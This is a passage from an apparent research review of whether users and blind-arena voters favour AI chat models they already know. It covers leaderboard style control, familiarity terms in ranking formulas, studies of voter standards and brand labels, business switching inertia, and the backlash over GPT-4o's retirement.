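Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), a leaderboard from a company that sells training data, found similar effects. After Scale AI adjusted for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Users had tended to prefer slower answers, possibly because they took a longer wait as a sign of more careful thinking.

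Arena still uses style control, but not everywhere. Its public archive of past rankings contains versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, but only one version for code, images and video. In August 2025 Arena made the formula without style control the default for search, after noticing that style affected votes differently there. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds.

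All these features describe the answers, whereas familiarity depends on who is reading them. For a given pair of answers, z is the same whether the voter has used the old model for a year or has never seen it. If most voters are used to long answers, the length coefficient will include part of the effect of that habit, along with any real preference for detail, and style control will remove both. The effect of a familiar sense of humour or way of phrasing things will mostly stay in the model's score. Style control could therefore remove too much or too little, and its coefficients don't show which.

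LMSYS acknowledged that adjusting for length may remove some of the credit for better answers, because working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to test whether this happens.

### Terms for the model already in use

Two leaderboards have added terms that resemble φ. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into blind battles between two randomly chosen models. Models from the same company as the earlier answers had an advantage, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Arena added an indicator for whether the company was the same to its formula in May, and another for a tendency in these battles to favour the answer on the left. It did not publish the size of either effect.

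SEAL Showdown also interrupts a chat to show two unnamed answers, one of them from the model the user was already talking to. Scale AI's formula includes an "in-flow indicator" for that model. Each model is the current one in some comparisons and the challenger in others, so the regression can separate the effect of being current from the model's overall strength. That variation is missing when every voter is used to the same model. Scale AI did not report the indicator's coefficient.

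These terms can absorb a bias without showing that it comes from habit. Scale AI's users choose which model to talk to, so they may have picked one whose answers suit them. Models may also be better at continuing conversations that they or related models began. LMArena found that Gemini models did better in later rounds when another Gemini model had given the previous winning answer. But voters had just chosen that answer, so they may also have liked Gemini's style from the start. An indicator for the current conversation also captures little of what a voter has been reading for the past year.

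### Does one score per model fit the votes?

Adding φ to the formula makes sense only if the rest of the formula is roughly right. The formula gives each model one score, so the log-odds between models must add up. If A leads B by 0.2 and B leads C by 0.1, A must lead C by 0.3. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 and found that the log-odds don't add up this way for related models.

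They expected the failure, because two near-copies share most of their strengths and quirks. A voter compares them on the few details that differ, and the better one should win more reliably than it would against a very different rival, where taste matters more. They allowed for this with a multiplier, k:

log-odds that i beats j = k × (s_i − s_j)

They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for related ones. The estimate was 1.37 for versions of the same model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, although their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

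The timing of the votes does not seem to explain the effect. When Bakshi and colleagues gave every model a separate score for each week, the multipliers hardly changed. Unrelated models that joined Arena within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. How ties are counted matters more, because related models also tie more often. Counting each tie as half a win, as Arena does, reduced the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.19. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, with wider margins of error.

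Including these multipliers in the formula barely changes the order of the leaderboard. No model moved by more than 8 Elo points, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. Scores without the multipliers mainly misjudge the odds between related models, putting them about 9% too close to even on votes not used in the fitting. A company would use those odds to learn whether its new version beats the old one.

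They are also where a researcher would probably look for familiarity bias, and the effect of a multiplier can easily be mistaken for that bias. Suppose results against other opponents imply that a new version should beat its predecessor 46% of the time. With k at 1.37, it will win only 44.5%. A researcher who blamed familiarity for the shortfall would estimate φ at about 0.06, even though there was no bias. If the other results implied a 54% win rate, the new version would win 55.5%, and the same method would suggest that voters preferred the unfamiliar model.

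A formula for related models therefore needs both terms:

log-odds that i beats j = k × (s_i − s_j) + φ × (f_i − f_j)

Even this may be too simple. If similarity removes random variation from the comparison, a small difference in familiarity should also have a larger effect between near-copies, so k would have to multiply φ as well. A single φ estimated from all pairs would then be wrong for some of them.

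Familiarity might contribute to the pattern. If some voters are used to OpenAI's style and others to Google's, their biases favor opposite sides when the two companies' models meet, which brings the overall result closer to even. Between two OpenAI models, much of each voter's bias cancels. Bakshi and colleagues could not separate this kind of difference between voters from the effect of similarity on each vote. But even if half the voters were used to one company and half to the other, a φ of 0.3 would flatten the odds by only about 2%. The multipliers of 1.12 to 1.37 are much too large for differences in familiarity to be the main explanation.

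A company can avoid the similarity problem by having people compare the two versions directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate to within roughly 3 percentage points, and more votes would narrow that further. Votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many were collected. Direct votes are still subject to familiarity bias, and if all the voters are used to the old version, the result includes the full value of φ.

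## Do voters in blind arenas favour the models they know?

Estimating φ directly requires knowing which assistant each voter normally uses, and Arena's public votes don't include that. Researchers can still use the votes to test some predictions of a preference for the familiar. If people grow fond of AI writing as they read more of it, they should judge an old model less harshly over time. If familiarity matters more than quality, new models should lose to old ones.

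### The same models, judged for fifteen months

Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 blind Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. Some of these models were dated versions that companies had published as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, and others were open models with a single released version. The study left out names like Bard, because a company could replace the model behind the name.

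The study centres on the "both are bad" button. A voter is assumed to press it when even the better answer falls short of some minimum:

max(q_A, q_B) < r

Here q_A and q_B are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and r is the minimum quality the voter will accept. Voters may press the button more often because r has risen, because they notice more faults, or because something else has changed, such as the difficulty of their questions.

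The main regression gives each pair of models its own baseline:

chance of "both are bad" = the pair's baseline + β × months since May 2023

The estimate of β therefore depends only on how verdicts on the same two models changed. It was 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of mid-2023 and 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

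Harder prompts explain little of this. The estimate was still 1.57 points after adjusting for the prompts' language, subject, difficulty and length, and 1.30 for easy prompts in English. Companies can also change the settings of a "fixed" model, which often changes the length of its answers, but the rise was 1.16 points even among models whose answers had stayed the same length. It was 1.03 points when comparing only votes cast between one change to Arena's web page and the next.

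The same voters also became harsher over time. Arena's log identifies voters by a scrambled network address, which several people may share. Among the 24,508 addresses active for at least a month, the rate of rejecting both answers rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers also became harsher, with the chance of rejecting both answers from a given pair in their first recorded vote rising by 1.25 points for each month later they joined. They can't have learned these higher standards by voting on Arena, so they probably got them from using AI elsewhere.

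Choices between the two answers were much steadier than the rate of "both are bad" votes. In 2024 the stronger model won 66.5% of decisive votes, with no trend. The 95% interval for the change in that share over seven months was −1.9 to +1.9 points, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share became stable only in late 2023. In the first months of the data, when there were few votes, it fell by as much as 9.4 points.

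Rising standards can still affect ratings if "both are bad" counts as half a win for each side, as it does in Chen and colleagues' ratings. Suppose the stronger model keeps winning 66.5% of decisive votes, but decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of all votes. Its average score drops from about 62% to 59%, and its lead shrinks from about 82 Elo points to 65, even though nobody has changed their mind about which model is better.

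### Frozen models as a reference

A company that tracked complaints about only one frozen model would have wrongly concluded that the model was getting worse. It could correct this mistake by comparing the model with other frozen models. Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes rises over five months by 7 percentage points on one model's pairs and by 6 on pairs of other frozen models. Subtracting the shared rise leaves 1 point specific to the model.

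Chen and colleagues corrected for the shared rise in 18 models, measuring it for each model from pairs that did not include that model. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 seemed to be getting significantly worse, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

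The correction also roughly tests whether voters got bored with particular models, since voters tired of one model's stock phrases would have marked it down more than the others. Little of the decline remained after the subtraction, so boredom with particular personas probably explains little of the trend. Voters may still have tired of habits that most chatbots share, because that would lower every model's ratings at once.

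Longer experience with AI therefore did not make people more accepting of old models. Exposure may have made the models' style slightly more likeable, but something else outweighed that effect, most likely higher expectations as models improved. The average model on Arena in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average one from May 2023, yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes at the start and 20.6% at the end. However, the models improved so steadily that their effect can't be separated in the data from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

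None of this tests whether voters favour their own assistant. A constant preference would produce no trend. A preference that shifted as people changed assistants might have moved the stronger model's share, and the interval on that share is narrow, at ±1.9 points or only about ±0.09 in log-odds. But the share is an average over many pairs, so shifts in familiarity toward the stronger model in some pairs could have cancelled shifts toward the weaker model in others.

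### What wins a blind vote

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, analysed English-language Arena votes from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. He used a demand model, which economists developed to estimate how much buyers value each feature of a product such as a car. Here it estimates how much an answer's length, layout and tone, and its model's benchmark scores, each contribute to winning votes, and how much these contributions vary between people and between prompts.

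On average, voters preferred newer models. They also rejected both answers less often, in 11.4% of votes in the 2025 sample compared with 18.8% in the 2024 sample. Even if voters' standards rose after the period covered by Chen and colleagues' data, the models seem to have improved faster.

The success of newer models rules out a familiarity bias strong enough to cancel a year or so of progress, but not a smaller one. Caoui estimates that ten more points on an index of benchmark scores, which ran from about 8 to 73, raise the log-odds of winning by 0.34. A familiarity bias of φ = 0.3 would therefore cancel a lead of about nine points, and consecutive versions of one product may well differ by less than that.

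Voters agreed about capability much more than about style. The estimates imply that almost all voters prefer answers from models with higher benchmark scores, although coding scores help mainly with technical questions. Emoji help an answer slightly on average, but an estimated 47% or so of voters would prefer the same answer without them.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used the same two releases of Arena votes and had an AI judge score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. Accuracy affected votes more than any other feature, especially at the low end of the scale. An average voter would choose an answer scored 7 over one scored 3 about 73% of the time, but one scored 10 over one scored 7 only 57% of the time. Voters' preferences again differed most over style, particularly links, emoji and tables.

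A φ of 0.3 would also produce a 57% win rate. A bias that size could therefore make up for the difference between a perfect answer and one with a few errors, but not for an answer that is mostly wrong.

Habit could be one source of these differences in taste, but neither study recorded which assistant people used. The 2025 votes can't be matched to the same person across sessions, and Fradkin and colleagues treated every vote as independent. Some of the apparent difference between people may therefore be one person wanting different things on different days.

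One study simulated a service that picks among answers from ten models. If the service used only the prompt, users would prefer its choice to the answer from the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% of the time. If it also used each user's tastes, the figure would be 65%. The simulation assumes that tastes stay fixed from one prompt to the next. The PRISM studies followed real people and found that their past ratings added little to predictions, so 65% may be too high.

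### Votes from the French public

Arena attracts many engineers and AI enthusiasts. Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, attracts a broader public. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site opened in October 2024, requires no account and is widely used in schools and universities. It had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Visitors see the models' names only after giving feedback.

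In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes in which one answer won. They measured only the text a voter had seen before voting, then added features of that text to the Bradley–Terry model.

Bold text and varied vocabulary remained clearly associated with winning whatever else the researchers included in their analysis. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text raised the odds of winning by 27% when they considered it alone, by 19% alongside other formatting, and by 11% once they added length and language. Varied vocabulary, which they measured as the share of different words within each stretch of 50 words, raised the odds by 16.8%.

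The vocabulary result does not fit well with typicality bias. A word that has just appeared is usually easier for a language model to predict than a new one, so varied vocabulary should tend to make text less typical. If so, French voters favoured answers that were less predictable in this respect. But the measure may also reflect technical terms or specific detail, which voters could have valued for their content.

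The table shows each effect as the chance that an average voter picks an answer over an otherwise similar one. The last two rows are assumptions, included for comparison.

| Advantage of one answer | Chance of winning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Its model scores 10 points higher on a benchmark index | 58% | Caoui |
| Accuracy of 7 rather than 3 | 73% | Fradkin and colleagues |
| Accuracy of 10 rather than 7 | 57% | Fradkin and colleagues |
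| Longer by one standard deviation | 60% | Fradkin and colleagues |
| More varied vocabulary by one standard deviation | 54% | Zilinskas and colleagues |
| More bold text by one standard deviation | 53% | Zilinskas and colleagues |
| A familiar style, if φ is 0.1 | 52% | Assumption |
| A familiar style, if φ is 0.3 | 57% | Assumption |

Features with small effects, such as bold text, can still change a ranking because some models use them far more than others. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On the public leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

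It isn't clear which ranking is better. The unadjusted ranking correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. The difference between 0.72 and 0.70 could easily be chance. If style control had removed only bias, agreement with benchmarks would probably have improved.

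Blind voters ranked GPT-5.3, a recent OpenAI model, 47th before style control. This is some evidence against a large familiarity bias, since many French chatbot users have probably used ChatGPT. But Compar:IA gets its answers through developer services, so they may not look like those in the ChatGPT app. GPT-5.3's first place after style control could also partly reflect a preference for familiar phrasing, which that adjustment would not remove.

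With all the features included, bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange, but by only 3.1% when they voted after several. The figure for vocabulary hardly changed. People may become less impressed by bold text as they see more of it, rather than growing fond of it. Or people who continue a conversation may care more about content. Visitors decide for themselves when to vote, so the data fit both explanations.

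### Do individual voters have different favourites?

If many voters favoured their own assistants, their personal rankings of models should differ. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked the models separately for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times in an early set of Arena data. They then calculated each ranking's correlation with the overall ranking, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation averaged only 0.04 for Bradley–Terry rankings and 0.43 for rankings based on Elo ratings, updated after each vote.

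The evidence is too thin to support the paper's conclusion that the overall ranking misleads most users. The users studied submitted an average of 59 prompts and the data covered 20 models, so a typical user saw about six answers from each model. With six votes, chance typically moves a win rate by about 20 percentage points, so two people with identical tastes could easily get quite different rankings.

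The two averages come from the same votes, so the gap between them is another reason for doubt. A correlation of 0.04 would mean that the best models overall were hardly more likely than the worst to rank high for a typical person. Bradley–Terry scores can be extreme for a model that has won or lost all of its few contests, whereas Elo ratings start equal and move by at most 32 points per vote. The lower figure may therefore reflect the method more than people's tastes.

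Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted people's rankings from the topics and writing style of their prompts. These predictions had 35% less error than the average ranking for Elo, and 12% less for Bradley–Terry. But the researchers tested them on only 18 people. They also chose the design of their prediction models by how well it worked on the same 18, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be for new people.

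A better test would split each person's votes in half and rank the models from each half. If a person's two rankings agreed with each other more than with other people's rankings, that person would have stable preferences of their own, but the test would not show whether habit had caused them.

### Exposure within the arena

Voters also become familiar with models on the site itself, and Arena does not show every model equally often. In Chen and colleagues' data, Llama 3 70B appeared 182,232 times between April and August 2024, while one version of GLM-4 appeared 10,451 times in June and July. This hardly matters for most voters, because a few contests make a model much less familiar than daily use does. The log contains about 1.8 million votes from 492,000 network addresses, an average of fewer than four votes each.

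Unequal treatment of companies could matter more. Caoui notes that *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 critique of Arena by Singh and colleagues, raised the concern that some large companies have better access to the site's data. Private testing before release could also give a company an advantage, because trying several versions and releasing the most popular one would select for whatever voters like. Training on Arena's conversations and votes could have the same effect.

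If voters like familiar phrasing, both practices would favour models that sound familiar. A new model could then start with part of the advantage that the ranking formula assigns to an old one, even though the public had never used the new model. Companies with more data or more private tests would be better placed to gain this advantage.

### Can voters tell which model they are reading?

Voters can still see a model's style when its name is hidden. Caoui found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini put tables in roughly 30% to 40% of their answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 24%, while Anthropic's models rarely used them. Models from xAI and Google wrote the longest answers, and Anthropic's wrote consistently shorter ones. Over time, answers from OpenAI's models had become easier to read, while those from Anthropic's had become harder.

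A single habit, such as using tables, is weak evidence of which model wrote an answer. Caoui's 2025 sample had 52 models, and about 10% of all answers contained a table. If every model appeared equally often, an answer would have a 1.9% chance of coming from o3. If o3 uses tables in 35% of its answers, the presence of a table raises that chance to only about 7%.

Several habits together are a better clue to a model's identity than one alone. Chae and colleagues' classifier, for example, could often recognise a model just from its choice of stock sentences. But software can compare thousands of examples, so this doesn't show that people could do the same.

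Regular voters get practice at recognising models, because Arena reveals the names after every vote. The most active 1% of network addresses cast 22% of the votes on frozen pairs. If any voters can recognise models by their style, the most active ones probably can, and they have a large influence on the ranking.

In 19% of the Compar:IA votes that Zilinskas and colleagues studied, the visitor had chosen which two models to compare, which makes the models easier to identify. The visitor only has to work out which answer came from which model, and recognising a familiar trait of one model might be enough. Researchers could check whether a popular assistant does better against the same rival when visitors choose the pair than when the site chooses it at random. A difference would suggest that voters favour models they know, although people who choose their own pairs may also ask different questions.

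An arena could test the effect of recognition by asking voters, after they vote but before the names appear, to guess which models wrote the answers and to say which assistant they normally use. If voters favoured their own assistant only when they guessed correctly, they would probably be responding to its identity, but if they favoured it just as much when they failed to recognise it, they would more likely be responding to its style.

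## Do users favour the assistant they know when they can see its name?

Outside blind arenas, people nearly always know which assistant they are using. Status quo bias, brand loyalty and a liking for the assistant's style can then all affect what they think of it.

### The first assistant people tried

In a survey by Awan and colleagues, 139 people rated ChatGPT. The 100 who said it was the first AI assistant they had used gave it an average satisfaction score of 4.16 out of 5, while the 39 who had started with a different assistant gave it an average of 2.82. The survey collected 388 responses in late 2025, but these ratings come only from its second wave, which had 237 respondents.

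Awan and colleagues describe the gap as consistent with anchoring or status quo bias. With anchoring, a person's first assistant would set the standard for later ones. Someone who began with ChatGPT would see its answers as normal, while someone who began with Claude would notice where ChatGPT differed.

The gap seems too large for habit alone to explain. The reported averages and spread imply it is about one and a half standard deviations within each group, roughly three times the average effect of exposure in Bornstein's meta-analysis.

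People who started with another assistant may have different tastes or needs. Many of them may also use ChatGPT only as a backup. Only 12 of the 139 ChatGPT users said they had switched to it from another main assistant, so at least 27 of these 39 people had not. Someone who has tried both, prefers Claude and keeps ChatGPT for occasional use would reasonably give ChatGPT a low score.

Dissatisfied users may also have stopped using ChatGPT before the survey. The survey asked only about assistants that people had used in the past six months, so it missed anyone who started with ChatGPT in 2023, disliked it and gave up. This could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. If nobody in the other group had left, explaining the whole gap would require about 74 people to have left for every 100 who stayed, and all 74 to have given ChatGPT the lowest possible score.

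People who had used ChatGPT longer were slightly more satisfied with it (a correlation of 0.18). This would be expected if people grew fonder of ChatGPT with use, but the same pattern would appear if unhappy users stopped using it. The weak correlation also doesn't rule out an effect of exposure, because most of the liking develops early on Zajonc's logarithmic curve.

The respondents were also unusual, since they came largely from technology forums and about 80% used AI chat tools daily. The comparison was exploratory, one of several that the researchers made among ChatGPT users without adjusting for the number of tests. A gap this large is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the survey can't show what caused it.

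The same data would allow a better test. Respondents rated every assistant they used, so researchers could compare each person's score for ChatGPT with that person's scores for its rivals, which would remove the effect of some people being harder to please. If being first matters in itself, Gemini and Claude should also get higher scores from people who started with them than from people who didn't. Awan and colleagues report this second comparison only for ChatGPT, and the other groups would be small, with about 18 people who started with Gemini and 13 with Claude.

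Most respondents had recently used at least two assistants, and not everyone stays with the first one they use. Of the 14 people who had switched to Claude as their main assistant, 11 came from ChatGPT.

### Habit or lasting taste?

Someone who used ChatGPT yesterday will probably use it again today. Yesterday's use may have made today's more likely, which economists call state dependence. Or the person may simply have a lasting taste for ChatGPT that explains both choices. A simple formula includes both possibilities:

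value of an assistant today = lasting taste + δ × (1 if the person used it last time, otherwise 0) + chance influences

Here δ (delta) measures state dependence. If it is zero, a person's last choice has no effect on the next one.

Differences in taste can look like habit. Suppose half of a group choose ChatGPT for 80% of their questions, the other half choose Claude for 80%, and δ is zero. Across the whole group, people who chose ChatGPT last time choose it again 68% of the time, while people who chose Claude last time choose ChatGPT 32% of the time. A researcher who assumed that everyone had the same tastes would conclude that habit was strong.

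The order of each person's choices can show whether past use affects them. In this example, shuffling each person's choices would leave the 68% unchanged. If past use did matter, a person's choices would tend to come in runs, such as a week of ChatGPT followed by a week of Claude, and shuffling would break them up.

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi used this test in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia* (2010), with records of households' purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice. They found inertia even after allowing tastes to vary flexibly between households, but it disappeared when they shuffled the order of the purchases. Buying a brand because it is discounted that week doesn't show a lasting taste for it, yet they found that such purchases also made households more likely to buy the brand again. Loyalty explained the results better than search effort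 or learning about quality did.

State dependence can have good reasons, such as skill with a product or the effort of switching. Handel's *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013) estimated the combined effect at a large employer that redesigned its health plans and required all staff to make a new choice that year. In later years prices changed, but employees who did nothing stayed in the same plan. By comparing these choices, Handel estimated that inertia cost the average employee about $2,000 a year.

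The main plans in Handel's study covered the same doctors, so loyalty to a doctor can't explain the result, though it may have kept Harvard's employees in Blue Cross. But the $2,000 still combines the time and effort of switching, failure to notice the new prices, and any bias toward the current plan.

An AI subscription that renews automatically is like the health plan, because a person who does nothing keeps it. Choosing between two assistants that are already open on a screen is more like choosing margarine. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of δ for chatbots. Companies that offer several models in one app could probably estimate it from their own records if users choose the model themselves.

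### Do companies stay with the models they know?

More evidence exists about businesses. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied how firms use AI models through Microsoft's Azure cloud and through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most firms with several models still relied on one for more than 90% of their use.

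Demirer and colleagues think these firms were mostly experimenting with the other models. The figures also show that using two assistants, as most of Awan and colleagues' respondents did, does not necessarily mean dividing work between them.

A firm's reliance on a single model is not by itself evidence of inertia. A firm with one product could review its options every month and keep finding that the same model suits it best. The firm-level data come from Azure, which did not yet offer Anthropic's models, so a firm that also used Claude through another service could appear to rely on a single model.

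Prices give a stronger reason to suspect inertia. Anyone with suitable computers can run an open model, but a closed model is available only from its maker or the maker's partners. Open models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark score. Yet their share of OpenRouter use rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Caoui cites a 2025 study by Nagle and Yue, who found that OpenRouter's users kept choosing closed models even when open ones were cheaper and better.

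Switching models is technically easy on OpenRouter because every model uses the same interface. But Demirer and colleagues point out that benchmark scores may miss important differences between models. Customers may also worry about privacy or customer support, or trust a well-known brand more. A company would still have to test its prompts on the new model, and if AI is a small part of its costs, an 87% saving may not justify the work. Some customers may be biased toward the models they know, but we can't tell how many from low prices alone.

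Rapid turnover is evidence against strong attachment to particular models. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led in usage on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December had about 60% of all use, up from about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February.

Yet a growing market can have high turnover even if existing customers never switch. If use of the models outside December's top ten stayed constant from September to December, a 75% rise in total use would cut their share from 70% to 40%. New projects could account for all of that growth while old projects kept using the same models. To measure inertia, researchers would need to follow the same customers before and after a better model appeared.

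Customers may be more attached to a company than to any one of its models. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, the model mainly drew usage away from earlier Sonnet models. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that only 11% of enterprise teams changed providers in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used.

Status quo bias could produce this pattern, but so could contracts, security approvals and a real preference for how one company's models work. Caoui's analysis of blind votes found that people differ in their tastes for style, so customers could sensibly stay with different providers. Market shares changed substantially even though switching was low. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models grew from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%.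 Companies can add a new provider and give it most of their new work without dropping the old one.

### The same model under another name

An experiment that gives people the same model under different names can separate the effect of the name from the effect of the product, which usage records can't do.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, came close to testing this. They had 162 people use one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Each person first saw a page about a model from the same family. The page described the model they would use, a stronger one or a weaker one, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read that they were using GPT-5. Participants rated the model before and after the tasks. The table gives the ratings from before the tasks, when participants had seen only the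 page.

| Model described on the page | Usefulness and ease of use (out of 5) | Intelligence (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the real one | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| The real one | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Weaker than the real one | 3.96 | 4.79 |

After the tasks, people who had read about a stronger model lowered their ratings, and people who had read about a weaker one raised theirs. Some of the gap remained, although the paper gives no figure for it. By design, the people who had read about a weaker model were using better models on average, yet they still gave lower ratings afterwards. The description must therefore have had an effect that lasted at least one session.

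The quality of people's finished work depended on which model they actually used, and the model's description made no significant difference. The quality of their work also did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. Their opinion rose when the model exceeded their expectations or when they became more confident in working with it. A heavily publicised new model could therefore get worse reviews than an equally good one with a modest launch, even if users felt no loyalty to its predecessor.

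The descriptions favoured newer models, the opposite of what a bias toward the older model would predict. But the page also gave release dates and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, so the names may have contributed little to this result. Frequent chatbot users were affected about as much as other people. The researchers didn't record which assistant each person normally used, so they could not test whether people favoured their own.

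Morabito and colleagues conclude that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure expectations at least as much as the models themselves. Their experiment doesn't support such a strong claim about blind arenas, where voters don't see the names until after they vote. It also measured people's ratings of a single model, and expectations would have less influence on a direct comparison between two answers. The conclusion applies better to satisfaction surveys and thumbs-up ratings in named products.

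Klesel and Messer (2026) used an invented brand in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, so nobody could have been loyal to it. They offered 365 people in Britain a choice between two assistants, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Both were secretly GPT-4o mini. Only 4.7% chose the three-star assistant when they saw just the stars, compared with 39.3% when a label also showed that it used less energy.

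Klesel and Messer then compared satisfaction among the 173 people who had seen the energy labels. If we randomly picked one person who chose the five-star assistant and one who chose the energy-saving assistant, the first would be more satisfied about 63% of the time, counting ties as half. The stars may have caused the difference, but people who chose the energy-saving assistant may also have been less enthusiastic about AI to begin with.

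Labels can affect people's trust in an assistant more than its persuasiveness. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 Americans debated with GPT-4o under an invented American name, DiscoveryAI, or an invented Chinese one, ZhengheAI. Before the debate, participants trusted the Chinese-labelled assistant less on human-like qualities such as integrity and benevolence, but it changed their opinions about as much as the American-labelled one did. A user could also distrust an unfamiliar assistant but still accept its arguments.

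No experiment seems to have shown people the same answers under the name of their usual assistant and under a rival's name. Saraf and colleagues swapped the names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the same blog posts, but they used AI models as judges instead of people.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much a label can affect people's choices between two texts. Participants judged which text better matched a literary style, with one labelled human-written and the other AI-written. Swapping the labels raised how often people chose a given text by 13.7 percentage points, from 47.8% to 61.5%. Labels as plain as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had a similar effect.

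That shift is about 0.56 in log-odds. It is the effect of replacing the other label with the favoured one on the same text. If the labels help and hurt equally, the advantage over an unlabelled comparison would be about half that, or 0.28, which is close to the φ of 0.3 in the leaderboard example. The names of two AI models probably matter less to most people than whether a human wrote the text, although they could matter more to someone strongly attached to one assistant.

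## What did the replacement of GPT-4o show?

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a different model but kept the name ChatGPT, the opposite of an experiment that puts a new label on the same model. Many users noticed at once and wanted the old model back. Their protest can be compared with what people chose when they couldn't see which model was which.

### From removal to retirement

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and seven other models from the consumer app as it rolled out GPT-5. Old conversations with GPT-4o would reopen in GPT-5, according to the release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025). Ordinary users had no transition period, but developers could still use the old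 models through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model.

The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could select it again, and Altman said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever removed the model. He gave two different reasons for the protest. In a post quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, he admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people. In another, which appears in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on in their workflows.

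GPT-4o stayed available to paying users for another six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to other models and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It added that users could now adjust the warmth of newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers would keep it until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks.

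The 0.1% figure is hard to interpret. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, also reports campaigners' objections that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o and that paying users had to switch back to it by hand. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Willison notes that many people had stuck with GPT-4o while it was the default, and once GPT-5 became the default, many may have stuck with it out of the same inertia.

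The campaign continued after OpenAI retired the model. More than 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 28 February, and by 11 October 2026 a petition to keep GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures. Some campaigners now wanted OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that others could run it. The API was only a partial substitute. On 17 February, Wu reports, OpenAI withdrew the API version that had matched ChatGPT's, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date when GPT-4o leaves the API.

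### Blind comparisons of the two models

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, ran the most relevant test. It paid 490 evaluators to hold 850 conversations on personal subjects, including sensitive life advice, venting and casual chat. For each prompt, an evaluator saw one answer from GPT-4o and one from the chat version of GPT-5, labelled A and B in random order. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and 9% were ties.

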